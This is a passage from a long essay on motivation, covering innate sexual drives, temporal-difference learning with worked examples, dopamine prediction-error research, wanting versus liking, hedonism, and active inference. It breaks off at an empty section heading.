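Turner answers that imprinting doesn't solve the hard problem, because the senses could detect the mother's shape and movement all along. Turner can't think of a plausible proxy for a concept such as "someone is cheating me". But the two sides barely disagree about sexual attraction. The quail behaved roughly as proxy matching predicts, since they needed some real quail features at first but not later.

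Another suggestion in the same discussion is that genes connect to learned concepts through the body. Long before mammals had a large cortex, animals had circuits that controlled heartbeat, fear and mating. The cortex learns to predict what these circuits will do, so the thought of an armed stranger can make the heart race. Turner asked for evidence that this connects genes to abstract concepts. The women who responded to a neutral picture show that a learned image can come to trigger an innate bodily response, but not that attraction normally begins this way.

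Whichever account is right, reward can only attach to concepts the brain has formed without reward. For example, a teenager must be able to recognise a classmate before she can have a crush on him.

### Byrnes's guesses about attraction

*Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers* offers three ideas about how the human brain might do it. Byrnes describes them as speculation that he wrote quickly, without thoroughly reading earlier research. He also takes for granted some popular beliefs about men and women, which he expects to hold only on average.

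One idea is that the brainstem has innate detectors for sexually relevant shapes, like those he believes it has for snakes and spiders. This is the simplest proposal and best fits Turner's limits, because the detectors would work on raw visual input.

Byrnes also suggests that when people look closely at someone, they briefly simulate having that person's body. The simulation would run in the brain's system for touch and body position. Genes can specify the layout of that system, so innate circuits could read the other person's size and shape from the simulation, even though they couldn't find the learned concept of that person. Byrnes says he is still unsure about the details.

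Byrnes's third idea involves physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that shows up in heart rate, sweating and pupil size. If a woman's arousal suddenly jumps when she notices or thinks about a particular man, he proposes, the jump helps to cause sexual attraction. Tall or powerful men would then be attractive partly because dealing with them feels important. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also responds to whether the man seems to be a friend or an enemy, so fear alone would not be enough.

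Byrnes's favourite example comes from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. She agreed without enthusiasm to have coffee with a fellow student, felt her face flush and her stomach flutter, and decided that she was attracted to him after all. When she got home she threw up, and she spent the next week in bed with flu. Byrnes takes this as clear evidence that arousal can cause attraction. But Barrett may have mistaken the symptoms of flu for attraction, in which case the anecdote is evidence of how people interpret their bodies, not of what an innate circuit does. Byrnes's proposal predicts that jumps in arousal increase attraction only when they coincide with attention to a particular person, and that general excitement does not. Testing this could distinguish the two explanations.

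### A drive that arrives after ten years of learning

If genes can't target learned concepts, the reliability of human sexuality is surprising. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks it shows that evolution has solved a difficult problem. By puberty, a child's brain has spent a decade or more learning from experiences that evolution did not control. A strong new drive then appears, and most people come to want sex, usually with the opposite sex, before they have had any. Millidge infers that the drive takes hold largely without reinforcement learning. He also thinks it must be simple, because hormones spread throughout the brain and cannot wire up particular connections, and because people still have to learn how to find a partner. He hopes engineers could give an AI an equally reliable drive in a similar way.

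Millidge estimates that evolution gets the result it needs in more than 95 per cent of people. But what people want is sex, which is only a proxy for having children, as contraception shows. Millidge accepts this and points out that the desire for sex has survived even where its link with children has weakened. He is therefore arguing that evolution reliably produces a desire for sex, which is a smaller achievement than reliably producing a desire to reproduce.

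The sexual drive can emerge at puberty without rewiring what the child has learned. A comment on *The heritability of human values* argues that the innate reward function changes as the body develops, so that some things become more rewarding. In a rat study by Le Moëne and Ågmo that fits this view, castrated males showed no more interest in a receptive female than in another male. Testosterone made them spend more time near the female but did not affect the time they spent near the male. A hormone that reaches the whole brain can therefore change one want, if a circuit for that want already exists.

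Millidge's claim that the drive hardly depends on earlier experience is the weakest part of his argument. It may be true of the drive's strength, but the sheep raised by goats and the rats stroked in lemon-scented bedding learned part of what they would later find attractive well before puberty. If people are at all similar, childhood helps determine what they desire, though not whether they develop desire at all.

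People want sex before they have had it, which rules out the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which a person has sex by chance, enjoys it and then wants more. Reward could still explain the desire in other ways. When a woman who has never had sex looks at a colleague, an innate detector responds to his face, and looking at him feels good, so she looks again. She then imagines talking to him, which also feels good because thoughts can trigger reward too. Most people also feel arousal, and many masturbate, before they first have sex with anyone. A few simple rewards and a good ability to imagine might produce the whole desire, without any gene that refers to sex as a concept.

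Stories and gossip supply much of what a teenager imagines about sex, and almost every teenager has seen films about love, so she has some idea of what she wants before she has had it. Culture can't fully explain why she suddenly finds sex so interesting, though. She has also watched hundreds of car chases and news bulletins without developing a lasting wish to be in one, and rats mate without any stories to learn from.

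Unusual attractions show where the mechanism does not tightly control what people desire. Surveys reviewed by Le Moëne and Ågmo suggest that between 0.4 and 3.3 per cent of adults consider themselves asexual. Millidge treats attraction to one's own sex as a departure from what evolution required, but its objects are still other people. A fetish for rubber or boots is more informative about learning, because no gene can have specified rubber. A person with such a fetish has learned a new object of desire, much as the quail did.

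Quintana and colleagues think that a person's first sexual pleasures are especially able to fix sexual tastes. Such conditioning probably contributes, but it doesn't explain on its own which fetishes are common. Far more people have their early sexual experiences near pillows than near rubber boots, yet pillows are not a common fetish. Byrnes points out that many fetishes involve pain, disgust or touch in sensitive places such as the feet, all of which cause strong physiological arousal. Perhaps learning attaches desire most easily to things that already trigger an innate response. Experiments on female rats may support this idea. A dopamine blocker stopped them from learning to prefer males with an almond scent, but not from learning to prefer males of a particular strain, whose smell and colouring are natural to rats.

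## How reward spreads to cues, means and plans

Rats learned to want a jacket and quail learned to want terrycloth through sexual experience, though neither animal is born with these desires. People learn to want things even further from any innate reward, such as money or a university degree. The most exact account of how this could happen is temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s. The learner keeps a value for each situation it passes through and corrects that value at every step, without waiting for the final result.

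### Learning from one step to the next

On reaching a new situation, the learner compares what it expected a moment ago with what it has now. The difference is the prediction error:

error = reward + (discount × value of next situation) − value of current situation

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then changes the current value by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate:

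new value = old value + (learning rate × error)

Suppose a light comes on, a rat presses a lever, and food drops into a tray. Eating the food gives a reward of 1, while the light and the lever give none. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0.

On the first trial, the values of the light and the lever stay at 0, because each leads to a situation that is still worth 0. At the food, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the food's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the lever leads to food that is now worth 0.5, so the error at the lever is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the lever's value rises to 0.225. The light's value stays at 0 until the third trial, when its error is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20, and its value rises to about 0.10.

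| After trial | Light | Lever | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The values stop changing when every error is zero, which happens when the food is worth 1, the lever 0.9 and the light 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The light is now worth pursuing, although it has never fed the rat. If the rat finds a second lever that turns the light on, pressing it leads from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.81. The error is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, so the rat becomes more likely to press that lever again. Longer chains could link a salary to a job and a job to a degree. But at this discount, a situation twenty steps before the food would be worth only about 0.12, so a distant career could motivate a student only if the steps were few or the discount were mild.

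The light's value is still only a prediction. If the food stops coming, the values fall in the order they rose. On the first trial without food, only the food tray's value falls, from 1 to 0.5. The lever keeps its full value until the second trial and the light until the third. Because stored values lag behind events, experimenters can test whether an animal is relying on them.

### Devaluation and habits

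In a devaluation test, the experimenter makes the food less attractive while the rat is away from the lever, for example by feeding the rat until it is full or pairing the food with illness. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If the rat relies on the lever's stored value, it should press as before, but if it remembers which food the lever brought, it can work out that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

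Animals can act toward a goal or out of habit. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) describes how animals behave when they no longer want a food. Goal-directed animals stop acting to get it the very next time it is offered, while habitual ones are likely to respond anyway. Long training makes habits more likely, according to *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026). A commuter who changes jobs and then drives to the old office one morning is also acting out of habit.

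Even goal-directed animals may need to learn what an outcome is worth in a new state. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed some of them until they were full and let all the rats press without getting food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. Once the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped within a few trials. They had only eaten this food when hungry, so they had to taste it when full to find out it was now worth less. Hull's theory, which multiplies habit by drive, predicts that they would have pressed less from the start.

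A habit can therefore continue after the reward that produced it has stopped. But the commuter does not want to be at the old office, so habits do not explain how people come to care about something for its own sake.

### Means that become ends

Rigoli asks how people acquire new ends, meaning outcomes they value in themselves, and uses "reward function" to cover both learned and innate ends. One way is conditioned reinforcement, the learning that turns something neutral into a secondary reward. Rats will press a lever to turn on a light that used to come before food, but this doesn't show that they value the light in itself, because they may be hoping for the food.

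John Parkinson and his colleagues ruled out that possibility in 2005. They first taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats later had access to a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

The experiment shows that the cue no longer depended on the current value of sugar water, but the rats may not have thought of the cue as something to obtain. In temporal-difference learning, a cue with a high stored value produces a positive error whenever it appears, and this error alone would strengthen the pressing. An experimenter could decide between these explanations by making the cue unpleasant away from the lever and seeing whether the rats stopped pressing at once.

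Cues further from the original reward may become more independent of it. In experiments Robert Rescorla reported in 1980, rats learned that a light came before food, and later that a tone came before the light. After Rescorla devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Nobody has tested whether rats would also work to hear such a tone. If they would, a long chain of learning could separate a want from its origin, as Allport thought had happened to the banker who craved the sea.

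But secondary rewards normally fade when no primary reward follows them, while the banker's craving had grown. Fading doesn't always erase what an animal has learned, since a response that has disappeared in one cage can return in another, or after a delay. Researchers have not established whether secondary rewards recover in the same way. Rigoli also points out that people tend to form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them, which suggests that ends learned early may be harder to lose.

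Evolution might have favoured turning means into ends because planning takes a lot of time and effort. A hunter cannot trace every route to a meal, just as a chess player cannot trace every line of play to checkmate. Treating a reliable means as good in itself saves much of this work. But the learner, whether an animal or a trained machine, may then keep pursuing the means when it no longer serves the end.

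Rigoli's examples of human ends include generosity and respect for tradition, which are much harder to pair with food than a light is. Rigoli suggests that people generalise. Suppose a boy's family approves when he attends services, wears traditional clothes and obeys his parents. He might infer that these all show respect for tradition, and then pursue it in situations where nobody has ever praised him. (Shard theory, an account of human values that Turner helped to develop, also builds adult values from learned associations with reward.) Rigoli calls the suggestion speculative. Even if it is right, reward explains only why the boy cares about the examples. He needs some other ability to see what they have in common.

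### Taking on other people's ends

People may also acquire goals by watching others pursue them, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning. This differs from watching someone receive a reward, because that may teach the observer only how to get something they already want.

It is hard to test whether people come to like something because they saw someone else choose it. In a 2020 study by Anis Najar and colleagues, people chose between two symbols that paid money with different probabilities. They also watched another person choose, without seeing what that person won, and afterwards tended to favour the symbol that person had picked. They may have come to like the symbol, but they may equally have assumed that the other person knew which one paid better.

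Rigoli's best evidence comes from a 2008 study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what the others did to earn them. When the first children went back to earning discs for correct answers, their performance improved.

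The children had never exchanged the discs for anything or received them alongside another reward, so Rigoli concludes that they now wanted the discs for their own sake. But a four-year-old who sees other children collecting discs might suspect that the discs will be useful later, or might not want to be left out. Researchers could test for both by telling the children that the discs can't be exchanged for anything and seeing whether each child still works for them when alone.

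If imitative incentive learning is real, it would help explain why people in the same town want similar things even when their histories of reward differ. It would also require an ability to understand others early in the process, because a child has to work out what someone wants before she can want it too.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported from recordings in macaques that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembles the temporal-difference error (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Between 55 and 80 per cent of these neurons fired more when an unexpected reward, or a cue for one, appeared. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

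The rat's errors follow the same pattern once its values have settled. The unexpected light gives an error of about +0.73, the food gives 1 − 1 = 0, and missing food gives 0 − 1 = −1.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue that appears alongside the first, because the food is no surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons during such training, and the rats then learned about the second cue.

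The theory also predicts that dopamine will follow changes in value, because the error compares one moment with the next. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers used virtual reality to move mice suddenly closer to or further from a reward. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens briefly rose when the mice were moved forward and fell when they were moved back.

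### Learning backwards from rewards

A rival theory reverses the direction of learning. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that when something important happens, the animal searches its memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would predict. It then converts that record into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

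If a bell rings before every meal but only one ring in ten is followed by food, the chance that a meal had a bell before it is 100 per cent, and the chance that a bell will be followed by a meal is 10 per cent. On this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In one, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random, about 12 seconds apart on average. Temporal-difference learning predicts that the dopamine response will shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but it grew in every mouse. In another, a sound came 3 seconds before sugar, and the experimenters then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. Discounting should have weakened the response to the sound, but the response did not change significantly. In a third, they suppressed dopamine between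 the second of two cues and the reward. Their temporal-difference model predicted no learning, but every mouse learned.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found evidence against the idea that animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues before it. They trained 30 mice to expect water after an odour, and water followed the odour 75 per cent of the time. Some of the mice then began to get extra water without warning, while others got the same amount of extra water after a new odour. In both groups, half of all rewards now came without the original odour, so if mice learned by looking back from rewards, both groups should have responded to that odour in the same way. But only the mice that got extra water without warning licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response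 to it also fell more than the other group's.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this, because unannounced water makes waiting valuable. In the rat's case, if waiting came to be worth 0.3, the error when the light appeared would fall from 0.73 to 0.43. But the explanation depends on how the mouse divides up its time. A version of the model without the waiting period predicted no fall in either group, and one that assumed perfect timing predicted a fall in both. According to a commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), the results fit errors calculated from the animal's beliefs about what is happening in the task and when. Temporal-difference learning does not explain how the animal forms these beliefs.

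Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. With about a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average to learn. With ten minutes between trials they needed only 8.8, so both groups learned in about the same total time. Mice that had one-minute gaps but only six trials a day still learned slowly, so having fewer rewards per day does not explain the faster learning. The backward-looking model reproduced the rule that the number of trials needed falls in proportion as the gap grows, but the standard temporal-difference models that the researchers tried did not. The rule broke down at gaps of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

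In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) then tried to erase a memory. Mice learned that sugar followed each of two tones half the time. One group then heard the first tone repeatedly without sugar until they stopped licking to it. When sugar followed the tone again, they relearned within a few trials. Another group also heard the first tone without sugar, but between those trials they received sugar after the second tone. These mice relearned as slowly as if the first tone were new, and 40 per cent never relearned. The effect appeared even when the sugar after the second tone came days after the mice had stopped responding to the first. The backward-looking theory predicts this, because only a reward without the first tone before it can weaken the record that the tone comes before rewards.

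Support for the older theory has also grown. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Natalia Mesa, 2026) describes a study from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory. When the researchers activated one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine neurons fired a burst and were inhibited after a delay. The delayed inhibition in effect subtracts what happened a moment ago from what is happening now, as the temporal-difference formula requires. Untrained mice had the same circuit. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the backward-looking theory, replied that the finding does not rule out his theory.

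Neither theory yet explains all the results. The circuit and the virtual-reality experiment support temporal-difference errors, while the findings on spacing and erasure support learning backwards. In both theories, a cue can gain value through its relation to reward, which is the important point for human motives. Neither explains how the brain decides what counts as a reward. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, told Mesa that this is still unclear.

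### Dopamine without reward

Some dopamine signals do not track reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right for water, depending on whether they heard low or high tones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, but hardly responded to the water. This signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. It did not depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

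Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. When they stimulated dopamine release in this region, the mice became biased towards repeating the action they had associated with a sound. Similar stimulation in the ventral striatum, where dopamine responds strongly to reward, produced no significant bias. In their model, the action signal can't be used to learn which choice brings reward, but it can make a choice habitual once the animal has learned it through reward. People might therefore keep some routines partly because they have repeated them often.

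Dopamine may also help animals learn associations that don't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues recorded dopamine signals in rats that were learning to predict one neutral cue from another. Dopamine tracked errors in these predictions as well as errors in predicting reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats. The rats learned associations between cues, but the cues did not gain value. So dopamine could help someone learn to read a map even if the map was not rewarding.

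### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cues, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats can't report pleasure, so Berridge studies their faces. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. These rats no longer ate on their own, but when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet reward than normal mice did, but they didn't show more signs of enjoying it.

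Berridge and Elliot Valenstein also studied the electric current that makes rats eat voraciously. Olds had been puzzled that rats would work hard to receive it. The current did not make the rats react to sugar with more pleasure, even though they ate more. Opioid drugs did increase the pleasure reactions when Berridge's group injected them into small areas of the nucleus accumbens. This fits the evidence that opioids produce much of the pleasure of sex.

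Rats still make these faces after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain, so a face alone cannot prove that a rat feels pleasure. Some evidence also contradicts Berridge's view that dopamine makes cues attractive. *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* describes mice with a genetic change that probably weakened their bursts of dopamine. The mice had trouble learning actions that earned rewards, but they approached cues for reward normally.

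In an experiment that Berridge and Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) published in 2013, rats received a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a lever appeared, and they learned to back away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. Balleine's rats, by contrast, had to taste food when full before they valued it less. Temporal-difference learning with stored values predicts that the salt-deprived rats would have kept away, because everything they had learned about the lever was bad. An innate response to salt shortage may have immediately given a new value to the salty taste they associated with the lever.

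People may also want something without liking it much. Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction holds that repeated drug use makes the brain more sensitive to the drug and its cues, so a person in the later stages of addiction can crave a drug that gives them little pleasure. If wanting can grow without enjoyment, asking the engineer whether she likes redoing her calculations would not settle whether past rewards keep her at her desk.

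## Whether people act for reward or for goals

Past rewards may have taught the engineer to care about safe bridges, but that doesn't mean she is working for a reward tonight. People who say that all motivation is ultimately reward-seeking may mean that people seek pleasure, that they seek a reward signal in the brain, or only that past rewards shaped their goals.

Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* traces a famous statement of it to Jeremy Bentham, who called pleasure and pain our "two sovereign masters". Most versions include unconscious desires for pleasure, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so someone can't refute the claim just by saying that she never thinks about pleasure. Seeking pleasure is different from aiming at a reward signal, because the signals that make an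 animal want something don't always match how much the animal enjoys it.

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes aiming at pleasure from having desires that pleasure has shaped. Under what he calls inferential hedonism, a person's ultimate desires are only about their own pleasure and pain. Under reinforcement hedonism, ultimate desires can be about anything, but the mind strengthens them only through their association with pleasure and pain. For example, a father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake, even if that desire grew because her smiles delighted him. Garson thinks that accepting reinforcement hedonism and rejecting inferential hedonism could reconcile the two sides of the debate about altruism.

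### The experience machine and the burning house

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

If people aim only at pleasure, they should accept the offer as long as they trust the machine. If they aim at the reward signal, they should be happy with an even simpler device, an electrode that produces the signal without any novel. But if reward only shaped their aims, they may well refuse. An engineer who learned through praise to care about bridges now wants a bridge that stands up, and entering the tank would not get one built.

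Some refusals may reflect a dislike of change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had always lived in such a machine, close to half said they would stay. But the others chose to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasure.

A parent's self-sacrifice is a harder case for hedonism. Suppose a mother runs into a burning house to push her son out of a window, knowing that she will die and never enjoy having saved him. A hedonist can answer that the thought of leaving him is unbearable and that running in is the quickest way to end that pain. But then she should be just as willing to take a pill that made her forget him. Most parents would surely refuse that pill, and they would also refuse a drug that flooded the brain with reward signals.

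The mother's choice is easier to understand if reward merely shaped her desires. Past rewards can't have taught her to give up her life, because she has never done it before. But years of looking after the boy could have made her want his safety for its own sake, and the value she learned to place on it when pulling him back from a busy road would carry over to pulling him out of a fire. This version passes both tests, though partly because it allows people to have almost any aim. Researchers can test it only by studying how desires form.

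Peter Carruthers, in *Human Motives* (2024), defends a position between these claims. He thinks feelings drive decisions, but people need not be aiming at feelings. When someone imagines an option, the feeling it arouses becomes part of how she pictures it and makes it attractive or repulsive. She doesn't have to forecast how she will feel later. He also thinks pleasure represents its object as good, somewhat as vision represents a wall as white. On this view, the mother is responding to how much her son matters, not to her own comfort. His view can also explain why people turn down the experience machine. Life inside it would feel wonderful, but the thought of abandoning one's family for it feels bad now.

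### Motives without any expected reward

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argues in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009) that a motive does not need a reward behind it. He argues that a mind could contain mechanisms that create motives much as a puff of air makes the eye blink. Seeing a certain kind of thing triggers a new goal, and the rest of the mind then plans how to achieve it. Nothing in the process estimates what the animal will gain.

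Evolution could preserve such a mechanism because of effects the animal knows nothing about. For example, young animals that felt an urge to pull objects apart might have learned things that helped them find food years later. This benefit explains why the species has the mechanism, but it isn't the young animal's goal, and it doesn't have to come as a reward that the animal could learn from.

This would explain why Harlow's monkeys opened puzzles without being fed for it. It also fits the burning house, if a child's scream directly creates the goal of reaching him. But Sloman's argument shows only that a mind could work this way. The explanation has some of the weakness of Harlow's "manipulation drive", because a theorist can propose a trigger for any activity. A mind with many triggers would also need some way to decide which motive to act on, and a ranking of motives by importance starts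 to resemble a value function.

Sloman's account predicts that a motive that comes from a trigger will appear the first time the animal meets the trigger, before any reward has followed. The motive should also keep appearing however often acting on it brings no reward, whereas a motive learned from reward should fade.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have tried to explain behavior without reward. In their theory, active inference, an agent has a model of the world that includes expectations about what it will sense, and it acts to make those expectations come true. For example, a healthy person expects to sense a body temperature of about 37°C, and if she senses that she is getting cold, she can put on a coat to warm up again.

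Surprise here is the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, the same measure used as the penalty in pretraining. Agents can't calculate surprise exactly, because they would have to consider every possible cause of what they sense. Instead, they reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and that they can calculate from their own model.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tried the idea on a standard reinforcement learning problem, using an agent with no reward signal or value function. A simulated car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. During 16 training trials, the agent couldn't act. Artificial forces repeatedly carried the car to the parking place, and the agent learned to expect this kind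 of movement. The researchers then removed the forces and let the agent act. It backed the car away from the hill, gathered speed and drove up, and it still succeeded when an unexpected force, like a gust of wind, pushed the car.

But Friston and colleagues had chosen the parking place and designed the training forces to lead there. The agent's expectations contained the information that a programmer would normally put into a reward function.

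The best-known objection to the theory is that an agent that avoids surprise should shut itself in a dark room. Friston and colleagues reply that this describes going to bed, but that it can't last, because a person in a dark room soon becomes dehydrated or short of sugar, and these states are surprising. They are surprising only because the person expects to be well fed and hydrated, and evolution must have supplied that expectation, just as it would have to supply a reward for drinking.

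*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that turns rewards into expectations. The probability of an outcome is proportional to *e* to the power of its reward. Suppose coffee is worth 2 to someone in the morning, tea 1, and no drink 0. Under the formula, they expect coffee with a probability of about 67%, tea 24%, and no drink 9%.

| Morning drink | Reward | Expected probability | Surprise |
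|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Tea | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Each unit of lost reward adds one unit of surprise, so the two columns carry the same information about what she prefers. Sajid and colleagues concede that in one sense the distinction between reward and preferred outcomes is false, but they still see a difference in what the agent tries to do. A reward maximiser would have coffee every morning, while an agent trying to match its expectations would have it on about two mornings in three. But *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) shows that, under one standard assumption, active inference leads to the same behaviour as a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varying its actions.

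Active inference offers a natural account of curiosity, because even an agent with no preferences has a reason to reduce its uncertainty. When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a simulated frozen lake, the active inference agent kept exploring, as did a reward learner that tracked its own uncertainty, but a simpler reward learner did not. An active inference agent can also learn its preferences by coming to prefer whatever it usually experiences. This can look perverse to an observer, since the agent may settle into behavior that the observer would score as bringing very little reward.

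The experience machine is as much a problem for this theory as for hedonism. In these models an agent has preferences about what it senses, and the machine would supply the sensations the agent prefers. To explain why people refuse the machine, a defender would have to give the agent preferences about what causes its sensations, such as wanting them to come from a real friend. Such an agent wants something in the world, as most critics of reward-seeking believe people do.

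### Whether needs and motives explain anything

Psychologists often explain behaviour by a general need, such as the need for competence, a basic desire for mastery and success. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that such a need is a black box. Saying that people explore because they need to master their surroundings leaves out what produces that need, and in effect puts a smaller person inside the mind who does the wanting.

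Murayama and Jach don't think these explanations are circular, because assuming a need for competence lets researchers predict new behaviour, such as a preference for tasks that give feedback. But they think researchers stop investigating too early, because the need already seems to explain the behaviour.

They show how to go further with a model in which information is rewarding. A person notices a gap in her knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, and looks for the answer if the estimate is high enough. Finding the answer is rewarding, so she becomes more likely to look for that kind of information again. The answer also adds to her knowledge, which reveals new gaps. For example, a new birdwatcher wonders what a brown bird is, and a year later she wonders why there are four kinds of brown bird in the same hedge. She seems to have a strong need for mastery, though no part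 of the model represents mastery.

In the model, the reward of information explains why she starts looking, and the growth of her knowledge explains why she is still looking years later. Explaining both by the general need misses this difference. If the model is right, people who forgot what they learned should remain curious from moment to moment but not develop lasting interests.

Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan, who helped develop the theory of a need for competence, object in *Beyond reductionism* (2025) that this computational approach doesn't sufficiently explain what energises behaviour. Murayama and Jach had already admitted part of this. Their model assumes that people seek rewarding information, which is itself a small motive, and they think some such assumption will remain until researchers understand the underlying biology. Their own criticism therefore applies to reward theories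 too. Saying that a person acts because something is rewarding explains little without an account of what makes it rewarding and how the brain works that out.

### Making a meaningless picture rewarding

In the experiments on secondary reward, a light or a jacket gained value by appearing with something the animal already wanted. People apparently don't need this pairing. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, report six experiments in which people could learn from a meaningless picture as soon as the experimenters called it a goal.

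Student participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks of trials, a correct answer earned a "+1" and a wrong one a "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct answer made the goal pattern appear. The students learned from the patterns, though less well than from points.

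In the first main experiment, with 54 students, each block contained one to four pairs of patterns. Only one pair mattered on any trial, and the screen showed which one, but learning still got steadily worse as the number of pairs rose. The students recognised the goal patterns as reliably as points, so they hadn't simply lost track of the goal. Molinaro and Collins think holding goals in working memory, the small store people use to keep a phone number in mind, left less capacity for learning the keys.

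They then tested whether a simple rule would reduce the load. Another 51 students saw eight figures that varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals (for example, every filled figure was a goal). In others, students needed all three features. Each goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but students learned the keys better when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a short rule, which they can store in long-term memory and apply with little effort.

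One explanation, based on learned values, is that the patterns slowly became rewarding through repetition, as the light did for the rat. Two further experiments count against a simple version of this explanation. Showing the goal patterns more often did not improve learning, but switching the labels, so that the same pattern was sometimes a goal and sometimes not, made learning worse. Repetition may still have some effect, since in an experiment that used the same patterns throughout, students began with no preference for the goal patterns and gradually came to like them more than the others.

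These results show that people can make a new outcome rewarding without first pairing it with an old reward, but old rewards may still play a part. The students were doing what an experimenter had asked, and being right or helpful may already have been rewarding to them. People have also long associated the word "goal" with success. Molinaro and Collins also note that they chose the goals for the students, and that goals people set for themselves may work differently.

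Goals may even determine which differences between situations a person notices. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, describe someone planning a walk to the park. If she only wants to get there, all the routes are the same to her, but if she also wants coffee, she distinguishes the routes that pass the café from those that don't. In standard reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the description of the world and the reward separately. Amir and colleagues propose that both come from the agent's goal. But their model takes the goal as given and assumes that the agent can already predict what its actions will lead to. For example, the walker must already know where the café is to tell which routes pass it.

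### Choosing goals by expected surprise

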